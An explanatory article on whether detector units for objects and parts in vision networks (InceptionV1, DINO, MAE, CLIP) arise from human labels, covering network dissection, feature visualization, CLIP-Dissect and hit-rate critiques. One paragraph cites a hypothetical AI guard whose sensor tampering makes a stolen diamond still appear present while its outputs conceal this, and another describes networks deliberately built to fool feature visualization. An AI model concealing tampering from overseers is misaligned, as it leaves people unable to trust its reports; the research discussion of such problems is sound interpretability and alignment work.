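# Object and part detectors in vision networks trained with and without human labels

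## Training vision networks with and without human labels

Object and part detectors are units in a vision network that respond strongly to one kind of thing, such as a dog, a wheel or a window, and only weakly to most others. Elsewhere in computer vision, "object detector" usually means a complete program that draws boxes around objects. Many of the best-studied detector units come from networks trained on photographs that people had sorted into categories. Newer self-supervised networks learn from unlabeled photographs, and some rival the older kind on standard tests. Researchers can compare the two kinds of network to study how much the detectors depend on human labels and how much they form from the images themselves.

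In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known unit that they believe detects dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. The unit is in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to synthesise an image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. The image has impossible geometry but clearly shows what the unit responds to, and the photographs that excite the unit most agreed with it. More than a hundred of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so the network was trained to tell dogs from other things and from one another. But nobody labelled dog heads or assigned a unit to detect them. This example doesn't show whether the unit would exist if the dogs hadn't been labelled either.

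### Units and response maps

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which processes an image in a sequence of layers. A layer has up to several hundred channels, each with its own filter, a small grid of weights covering perhaps 5 by 5 positions. The network slides this filter across the output of the previous layer. At every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the channel's response map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Here, "unit" means one channel. If a unit detects dog heads well, its response map has high values where the dog's head appears in the photograph.

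Each layer takes the previous layer's response maps as input, so its units build on earlier units. Activity in an earlier unit at a given position excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In an early layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The positive weights from simpler curve detectors to these units lie along the shape of the curve. In later layers, they traced a car detector to units for wheels and windows, and a dog head detector to units for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Training on labels for whole objects could therefore, in principle, produce detectors for their parts. If wheels help to identify cars, training on the category "car" may produce a wheel unit without a label for wheels.

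Another unit in the same network, however, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. They also speculate that similar features form across different networks and tasks. Their best evidence concerns a low-level feature, the curve detector, which they found in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. Curves appear in photographs of almost anything, so networks may share curve detectors without sharing much more specific units, such as dog-head detectors.

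Much of the newer evidence comes from vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, or token, of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the network adds to this a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also includes a class (CLS) token, which corresponds to no patch.

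These 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, twelve of them in the Base size. Each block begins with attention, which lets the tokens exchange information. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors, and each token's update is an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches their keys:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

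Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the dimension of each key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then applies a small two-layer network (an MLP) to each token separately. After the last block, the CLS token, which has drawn on every patch, serves as a summary of the image.

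The natural units to examine in this design are the neurons in the MLP's hidden layer, which has 3,072 per block in the Base size. Each neuron takes one value per patch, so its response map is a 14 by 14 grid. Researchers also publish attention maps, which show how heavily the CLS token weights each patch. These maps describe attention heads rather than individual neurons, so a map that neatly outlines a dog does not establish that any single neuron detects dogs.

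Architecture also matters when comparing these networks. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* that a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image, while attention relates all patches from the first block. Convolution also treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A convolutional classifier and a self-supervised transformer therefore differ in both architecture and training method.

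### Learning from categories

In supervised classification, the last layer of the network produces one score $z_k$ for each category $k$. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the category $y$ chosen by people:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training works backwards from this loss through all the layers, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The label acts directly only on the final scores, so it shapes a unit in the middle of the network only through that unit's effect on those scores.

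Two datasets, ImageNet and Places, recur in this research. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled mostly by the object they show. Its standard version has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million images, and the larger ImageNet-21k has 21,000 categories and 14 million images. Places is a collection of scenes with labels such as "bedroom" or "kitchen", and a widely used version has 365 categories and about 1.8 million training images. The difference is useful because if a network trained on Places contains a bed detector, it developed that detector with human labels for scenes but none for beds.

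### Learning from images alone

A self-supervised network needs a target that the images themselves can provide. The method called DINO makes one out of crops. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, cut each training image into two large "global" crops, typically covering more than half of it, and several small "local" ones, then altered them at random with colour shifts, blurring and similar distortions. Two networks of the same design process the crops. The student receives all of them and the teacher only the global ones. Each network ends in $K$ outputs, computed from the CLS token, which softmax turns into a probability distribution. Training adjusts the student so that its distribution $P_s$ for one crop matches the teacher's distribution $P_t$ for a different crop of the same image:

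$$L = -\sum_{g \in G}\;\sum_{v \in V,\, v \neq g}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(k \mid g)\,\log P_s(k \mid v)$$

In this formula, $G$ is the pair of global crops, $V$ is the full set of crops, and $P_t(k \mid g)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to output $k$ for crop $g$. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in classification, with the teacher's output in place of the human label. Nobody assigns meanings to the $K$ outputs. Training pushes the network to give the same output for different crops of an image, such as one that shows little more than an ear and one that shows most of the dog.

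The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$ and receive no training signal of their own. Each training step updates them by the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. Caron and colleagues found that the teacher performed better than the current student throughout training, which helps explain how the student can improve by imitating it. When they copied the student's weights into the teacher at every step instead, training failed to converge.

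If both networks gave the same output for every image, they would always agree but would have learned nothing, a failure known as collapse. DINO prevents this with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's recent outputs, so that no single output can dominate for all images. On its own, centring would push the teacher towards a flat distribution, which is equally uninformative. Sharpening balances this effect by dividing the teacher's scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. The teacher's temperature starts at 0.04 and rises to 0.07, while the student's is 0.1. The loss contains no term that pushes different images apart, so *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, classes DINO as self-distillation rather than contrastive learning.

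Caron and colleagues trained DINO on the ImageNet photographs without their labels and used the labels only afterwards, to evaluate it. They froze a small transformer trained this way and classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features. This assigned 78.3% of the test images to the correct category out of 1,000. The network as a whole clearly contained information about human categories, but the vote used entire feature vectors, so the result does not show whether any single unit carried that information.

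Two successors scaled up the method. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second loss, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and replaced centring with the Sinkhorn-Knopp balancing procedure. It trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 142 million images retrieved for their similarity to curated datasets. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion web images, mixed with ready-made datasets. It also added "Gram anchoring", which keeps the similarities between patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. Without it, the network's patch features became worse for outlining objects after about 200,000 steps, even as its classification of whole images kept improving.

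Masked autoencoders (MAE) have a quite different task, which involves no teacher and no comparison of crops. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove a random 75% of an image's patches, which leaves 49 out of 196. An encoder, the part they want to keep, processes only those 49. A much smaller decoder then takes the encoded patches, together with a placeholder vector for each missing one, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of masked patches:

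$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the $n$ pixel values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction. When training ends, they discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images.

The high masking ratio matters because neighbouring patches resemble one another. When only a few are missing, a network can fill the gaps by extending lines and textures, which hardly requires representing objects. He and colleagues measured the effect with a linear probe, a single layer trained on labels while the encoder stayed frozen. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% with light masking to 73.5% with 75% of patches masked. A deeper decoder also helped, raising the probe's accuracy from 65.5% with one block to 73.5% with eight. In their explanation, the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels, so a deeper decoder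 takes over that work and leaves the encoder's output more abstract.

Much of the information in an MAE encoder is not in a form that a linear layer can use. When He and colleagues retrained the whole network on labels instead of freezing it, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Oquab and colleagues contrast MAE with their own method, DINOv2, whose features work well without this retraining. Both methods are called "self-supervised" because they train without human labels, but they have less in common than the shared name suggests.

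### Learning from captions

CLIP falls between the two kinds of training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both turn their input into vectors of the same length. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, it computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. The loss treats the matching text as the right answer for each image, and the matching image as the right answer for each text:

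$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ is learned along with the network's weights. With batches of 32,768 pairs, the network has to pick each image's caption out of 32,768 candidates. Unlike DINO's loss, this one pushes mismatched items apart.

CLIP's training signal contains many human concepts, even though no annotator chose from a fixed list of categories. If captions on pictures of dogs tend to contain the word "dog", a unit for dogs helps CLIP match images to captions. Radford and colleagues also used words to select the images. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They note that earlier papers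 variously described closely similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. For the question of where detectors come from, CLIP is best counted as supervised by human text, so a dog unit in CLIP is poor evidence that a network can learn a dog detector from images alone.

### Three explanations for the dog-head unit

Labels may cause object and part detectors to form. A unit that detects dog heads, for example, may form because it helps the network choose correctly among categories that people defined. If so, a network with the same design, trained on the same photographs without labels, should have few or no such units.

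Images alone may be enough for a network to learn a dog detector. A dog's eyes, snout and fur often appear together in photographs, and a network that captures the regularities of photographs will capture that one. If so, the detector should appear in DINO and MAE, which are trained without labels, as well as in InceptionV1, which is trained with them.

The training task may instead determine which detectors a network learns, regardless of whether the targets come from human labels. DINO is trained to match crops of the same image, which favours features that stay constant across an object, while MAE is trained to fill in missing pixels, which favours exact colours and textures. If so, the two networks should contain noticeably different detectors, even though neither uses labels.

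Some researchers have supported more than one of these views, and different views can be true of different detectors in the same network. The cleanest test keeps the architecture and the photographs the same and varies only the training task, but the published networks allow this only in part. Caron and colleagues come close by comparing a small transformer trained with DINO on ImageNet with a supervised transformer of the same size. Comparing CLIP with DINO changes both the images and the task.

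The question matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because a system may hold information that people need and cannot read. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible course of action. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there after it has gone. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, but it outputs only a picture. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. That should be easier if networks trained on raw data learn human-like concepts on their own, which is roughly what John Wentworth proposes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He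 suggests that the physical world can be summarised compactly, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learning systems will converge on them. A dog-head unit in a network trained without labels would be a small piece of evidence for this hypothesis. That evidence might not extend to abstract concepts, since a dog's head is a physical object, and one commenter on Wentworth's post finds the idea more plausible for "trees" than for "justice".

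## How a unit is tested for a concept people can name

To compare how many dog-head units two networks have, researchers need a rule for deciding when a unit counts as one. They found the first examples by looking at images, but a layer can have thousands of units, and two people may name the same unit differently. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed a test that a computer can run on every unit in a layer. The detector counts that researchers compare across networks depend on the details of such tests.

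### Network dissection

The test needs images in which people have already marked what is where. Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled", from five existing collections. It has about 60,000 images and 1,197 classes of six kinds:

| Kind | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
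| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The six counts add up to 1,376, and the paper does not explain why its stated total is lower. Most labels are assigned pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

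The network under study processes every image in Broden, and the test records the response map of each unit. It pools a unit's responses from all positions in all images and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is the response of unit $k$ at a single position. On a 14 by 14 map, 0.5% is about one position per image on average. A unit that responds only to buses would have many such positions in the few images that show buses and none in the rest.

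A response map is much coarser than the image, so the test enlarges it to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid positions smoothly. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. The test compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that Broden labels as concept $c$, by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

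$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same kind as $c$. For "wheel", for example, they exclude images without any part labels. A unit is a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if it passes for several concepts, it is named after the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts detected by at least one unit. A layer with five dog units and one wheel unit has two unique detectors.

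Suppose a unit's masks cover 200 pixels in total, wheels cover 800, and the two overlap on 100. Together they cover 200 + 800 − 100 = 900 pixels, so the IoU is 100/900, or about 0.11, and the unit passes as a wheel detector. Yet half of its masked area lies outside the wheels, and it misses seven eighths of the wheel pixels.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lower still. A mask and a concept of equal area need to share only about 8% of that area to reach it. This is still well above chance, because a mask that covers a random 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU below 0.005 for any concept that doesn't cover the images entirely. The units that Bau and colleagues chose as examples for the project's website score between 0.058 and 0.293. The team also reports that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

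### Large concepts and loose thresholds

Fixing the mask at 0.5% limits the score of any concept that fills much of the images. Assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count for a concept, as it roughly does over the whole dataset. Let $f$ be the share of those pixels that the concept covers, and let $f$ be larger than 0.5%. The overlap cannot exceed the mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the concept, so

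$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{f}$$

A concept that covers 5% of the pixels can reach 0.1 at most, and one that covers 12.5% or more cannot pass, however closely a unit follows it. These percentages are shares of all the pixels, including those in images where the concept is absent. A concept that fills half the picture but appears in only one picture in a hundred therefore covers 0.5% overall, and the limit does not affect it.

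The assumption fits colours best, because every image has colour labels. The eleven colour names divide all the pixels among them, so an average colour covers about 9% and can score no more than about 0.055. The assumption can fail for other kinds of concept. For example, if a unit responds mostly in images that have part labels, its mask covers more than 0.5% of those images, and the limit for parts rises in proportion. Apart from colours, the limit is most likely to affect concepts such as sky and walls, which can fill large areas of many photographs.

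Loosening the threshold has a different drawback, because it can give a unit a more general label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried thresholds that kept between the top 0.25% and the top 4% of a unit's responses. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose threshold both matched "brown" best. A threshold stricter than 0.5% missed some objects. The name dissection gives a unit therefore describes its strongest responses, and its weaker responses may be to something much more general.

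### Checking the labels against human judgement

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes from Places. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw 15 images for each unit, with the regions of strongest response highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study.

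At the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of dissection's labels and 91% of the human-written ones. At the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already confirmed a human description. At the fifth layer, that was 194 of 256 units.

Zhou and colleagues report that, at the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of dissection's object labels and 75% of its part labels, though there were only 16 part units. They accepted 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of the human-written ones. Some disagreements were about how to describe a pattern. Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they had written "windows". The object and part labels, which matter most here, are usually reasonable descriptions of what excites a unit most.

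### Photographs and synthetic images

An older way to identify a unit requires no outlines. Researchers run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that excite the unit most. These photographs can mislead when two things usually appear together. If most photographs of dumbbells also show an arm, researchers cannot tell from the top photographs which one the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that a synthetic image can separate what causes a response from what accompanies it.

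Feature visualization starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's response, changes the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times. For a whole channel, the aim is to maximise the average response over the map:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} A_k(x)_p \;-\; \lambda R(x)\right]$$

where $A_k(x)_p$ is the response of unit $k$ at position $p$ of its map, $n$ is the number of positions, and $R(x)$ is an optional penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for images that look unnatural.

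Without any such restraint, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore use regularisers, which push the image towards something more natural:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They remove noise but also weaken real edges.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive these changes build up.
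- Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. They give the most lifelike images, but it can be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the second model.

Even a clear image may show only part of what excites a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, one synthetic image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers generated several more images at once and rewarded differences among them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Someone who saw only the first image could have counted this texture unit as a part detector.

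*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well these images help people predict what excites a unit. Participants saw images that excite a unit in InceptionV1 very strongly and others that excite it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only one strongly exciting image, their accuracy fell to 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than units picked at random.

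Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's responses, so people would probably do worse at predicting its response to ordinary images. The task may also favour photographs over synthetic images, since people are judging photographs. The results still show that synthetic images carry information about a unit, and that a simple set of top photographs usually carries more.

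Three of the same researchers later examined whether synthetic images can be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first built networks designed to defeat the method. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the original unit's response to photographs, but for synthetic images it substitutes the response of another unit or of a filter they designed. This let them make a unit's synthetic image look like the Mona Lisa. Altering the synthetic images for the entire last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

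Ordinary research networks are unlikely to contain such a circuit, so the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant here. Each unit in the last layer stands for one category, so its correct label is known. The researchers generated a synthetic image to excite each of these units, then compared the activity it caused in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

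Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This is compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, because a synthetic image can show what a unit responds to even if the network processes that image differently from a natural one. The experiment covered only last-layer units and one visualization method, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove mathematically that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values does not, in general, allow anyone to predict its value for other inputs, even if the function is a neural network. They recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining these images with other methods, such as photographs. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 was identified using both synthetic images and photographs.

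### Naming units with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced Broden's outlines with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The method takes any set of unlabeled photographs and any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

CLIP first turns each photograph $i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each word $m$ into a vector $T_m$. Their product, $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$, is large when the word suits the photograph. The network under study then processes the same photographs, and the method records the average of the unit's response map for each one. Finally it looks for the word that best fits the photographs which excite the unit most. The score that worked best in their tests, called SoftWPMI (for "weighted pointwise mutual information"), is

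$$\text{score}(m,k) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + w_{ik}\,(p(m \mid i) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(m)$$

In this formula, $p(m \mid i)$ is the probability CLIP gives word $m$ for photograph $i$, computed with a softmax over the products for all the words. The weight $w_{ik}$ represents how likely photograph $i$ is to belong among the examples of the unit's concept. It falls steadily from 0.998 for the photograph that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others.

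A photograph leaves the score unchanged if its weight is zero or if CLIP gives the word a probability of 1. Otherwise it lowers the score. For the top photograph, a probability of 0.5 lowers the word's score by 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 5.8. For the hundredth photograph, a probability of 0.001 lowers it by only 3.5, so mismatches further down the list lower the score less. The last term offsets the advantage of words that fit almost anything. Oikarinen and Weng estimate $p(m)$ from how well the word fits the top photographs of all the units in the layer, and set $\lambda$ to 1.

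The method was tested on last-layer units, whose correct names are known. In a ResNet-50 (a later convolutional design) trained on ImageNet, it picked the right name out of 1,000 for 95% of the units, compared with 16% when it used cosine similarity, a simpler way to compare responses with words. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places, it named 58% of the tested units correctly, compared with 44% for network dissection, even though dissection used Broden's human labels. Last-layer units are an easy case because training assigns a category to each one. For units throughout the two networks, crowdworkers rated how well the chosen word matched the ten top photographs. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random.

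The method also labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while dissection took more than four hours. It works on vision transformers too. In one trained on ImageNet, the units with the clearest names tended to stand for places, such as kitchens and highways, even though ImageNet's labels are mostly for objects.

CLIP-Dissect averages the response map, which discards where in the photograph the unit responded. This is its main weakness for studying parts. A wheel unit and a car unit may have nearly the same top photographs, which gives CLIP-Dissect little basis for telling them apart. Dissection can, because the mask of a wheel unit covers the wheels but not the rest of the car. Oikarinen and Weng report similar errors in early layers, such as "zebra" for a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue.

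### Concepts outside the vocabulary

Both automatic methods can find only concepts people have named. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that dissection will miss a unit for the corner of a room, because Broden has no such class. It may also miss a unit for the legs of wooden stools, which are only a small part of what Broden labels "chair". CLIP-Dissect has a larger vocabulary, but it depends on a model that learned from human text. It also finds a best word for every unit, even when none fits well, so it needs a minimum score. With the minimum Oikarinen and Weng chose, 20 to 30% of the units had no simple description. A network trained without labels might pick up regularities that people have never named. Both methods would then find fewer detectors in it, even if its units were just as selective as those of a classifier.

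This objection has only limited force when the question is whether labels produce nameable detectors. Both networks are tested with the same vocabulary, so if one has fewer matches, fewer of its units correspond to concepts on the list, though its units may be just as structured in other ways. Researchers can also extend CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary by editing a text file, or look at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly without using a vocabulary. When they use CLIP to name a unit in DINO, human text affects only the name, and the unit's responses still come from training on images alone.

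However, a vocabulary can suit one network better than another, and this objection is harder to answer. Oikarinen and Weng found the names of 267 of the 365 Places categories among Broden's classes, whereas most of ImageNet's categories are missing. A unit that detects bathrooms in a network trained on Places can match a Broden class exactly, but a unit that detects a single breed of dog in a network trained on ImageNet can match only "dog", and it will score lower because it doesn't respond to other breeds. Part of any difference between the two networks' scores may therefore come from Broden.

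### Hits, misses and false alarms

A second objection is that a unit should not be called a detector if it misses most images of its category or responds mostly to images from other categories. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied this standard to units that other researchers had described as detectors. They measured how many of a category's images excite a unit above some threshold (its hit rate) and how many of the images above that threshold belong to other categories (false alarms).

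One example is a unit in a late layer of AlexNet that looks like a Monarch butterfly detector if judged only by its top images, since 59 of the 60 images that excited it most showed Monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the test set, and 72 Monarch images did not excite the unit at all. A lower threshold for counting an image as detected includes more Monarchs but also many more images of other things.

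Gale and colleagues then retested 49 units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. The units came from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and VGG-16, another convolutional classifier. The test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. On average, each unit responded more strongly to the bus photographs than to the others. But only 58 of the best unit's top 100 images showed buses, and nine units had no buses in their top 100. One of those nine had the highest IoU for "bus" in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

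Some of their figures make the units look worse than they are because the categories are rare. For every unit they tested in AlexNet, at the threshold that best separated a category from the rest, at least 96% of the images above it were false alarms. But Monarchs, for example, made up only 1,241 of 721,536 images. If a unit responded to 95% of the Monarchs and only 5% of the other images, about 97% of the images it responded to would still be false alarms. The bus results are also better than they look. A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so 58 buses is nearly 200 times what chance would produce.

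The two tests also measure different things. Dissection checks whether a unit responds in the right place, using images in which every bus is outlined. Gale and colleagues checked whether it responds to the right images, using images with one category each. By their measure, a bus unit's response to a tram is a false alarm. A unit for wheels or rows of windows would do badly as a bus detector, though it might be a good detector of parts. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. They also grant that how selective a unit must be to be called a "detector" is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit should respond strongly to most images of its category, and that most of the images it responds to strongly should belong to that category.

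Their hit rates are harder to explain away, because the rarity of a category does not affect them. The appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* supports the same concern. The method's labels fit the top 0.1% of a unit's images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the label. The strongest responses of a unit that passes network dissection therefore overlap with a concept far more than chance would predict, but the unit may still miss most examples of that concept. Counts of such units can show whether one kind of training produces more of them than another, but not whether any single unit could reliably find dogs or wheels. Gale and colleagues retested only classifiers trained on human labels, so their results do not show whether units in self-supervised networks have better or worse hit rates.

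## The case that human labels produce object detectors

Detecting dogs, wheels and windows helps a network classify images into the ImageNet and Places categories, so training on those labels encourages units that detect these objects and parts. The strongest version of the argument for labels is that nothing else in training encourages such units. A network trained on a different task might need to detect only edges, colours and textures.

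If human labels produce object detectors, a classifier's detectors should reflect what its labels distinguish and change when the labels change. Removing the detectors should make classification worse, and networks trained without labels should have far fewer of them. Researchers tested all of these predictions on convolutional networks between 2014 and 2020. DINO and masked autoencoders have since surpassed the self-supervised tasks used in those tests.

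### Dogs and cars in ImageNet classifiers

InceptionV1 has many units for dogs, which Olah and colleagues find unsurprising because the network has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Over three layers, one chain of units responds to dog heads facing left and a mirrored chain responds to heads facing right. The chains inhibit each other, and later units combine them into detectors for heads facing either way. The network could have used a cruder solution that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

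The layer after the car detector has no dedicated car unit and instead spreads information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, because the network can still tell dogs and cars apart as long as they rarely appear together.

AlexNet shows the same emphasis on dogs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked crowdworkers to describe the units in its last convolutional layer. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, 15 of the 256 units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs, such as legs and bodies. The same architecture trained on scenes from Places had 15 units that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that detected lamps.

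The labels could explain these examples, but so could the images themselves. Roughly a tenth of ImageNet's photographs show dogs, so a network trained on them without labels would also learn from many pictures of dogs.

### Parts that help to identify an object

Parts offer a better test because the label "horse" may make a horse's ears more useful than its legs, or the reverse, even though a photograph of a horse shows both. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked in an AlexNet for detectors of 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. The network was trained first on ImageNet's categories and then to find 20 kinds of object, using human-drawn boxes around whole objects but no labels for parts.

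They did a lot to improve the units' detections before scoring them. For each unit and part, they fitted a regression that moved and resized the region of strong response to match the part. A search procedure then picked the combination of units that worked best together. A detection counted as correct if its box and the true one had an IoU of at least 0.4. The score was average precision (AP), which has a maximum of 100 and is high when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms.

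Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, the level Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set for a somewhat reliable detector. Horse torsos scored 72.3 and cat heads 59.1, but horse ears scored 6.6 and people's feet 2.6. Over all parts, the best combinations averaged 24.2 and the best single units averaged 19.0. Without the regression, the single-unit average fell to 6.1. For 71 parts, some combination found more than half of the examples, but often with many false alarms.

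Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how much each part matters for classification by blacking out one part at a time and recording how far the network's score for the object fell. The parts that mattered more tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers see this as support for the idea that the network learns the parts it needs.

Part size complicates that interpretation. Larger parts had better detectors (a correlation of 0.7), and blacking them out harmed recognition more (0.87). Holding size constant reduces the correlation between a part's importance and its detector's score to roughly 0.1, as calculated from these two figures and the original correlation. Small parts with good detectors are better evidence. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads each cover only about a fifth of the object but scored around 60, and all three matter a great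 deal for recognising the object.

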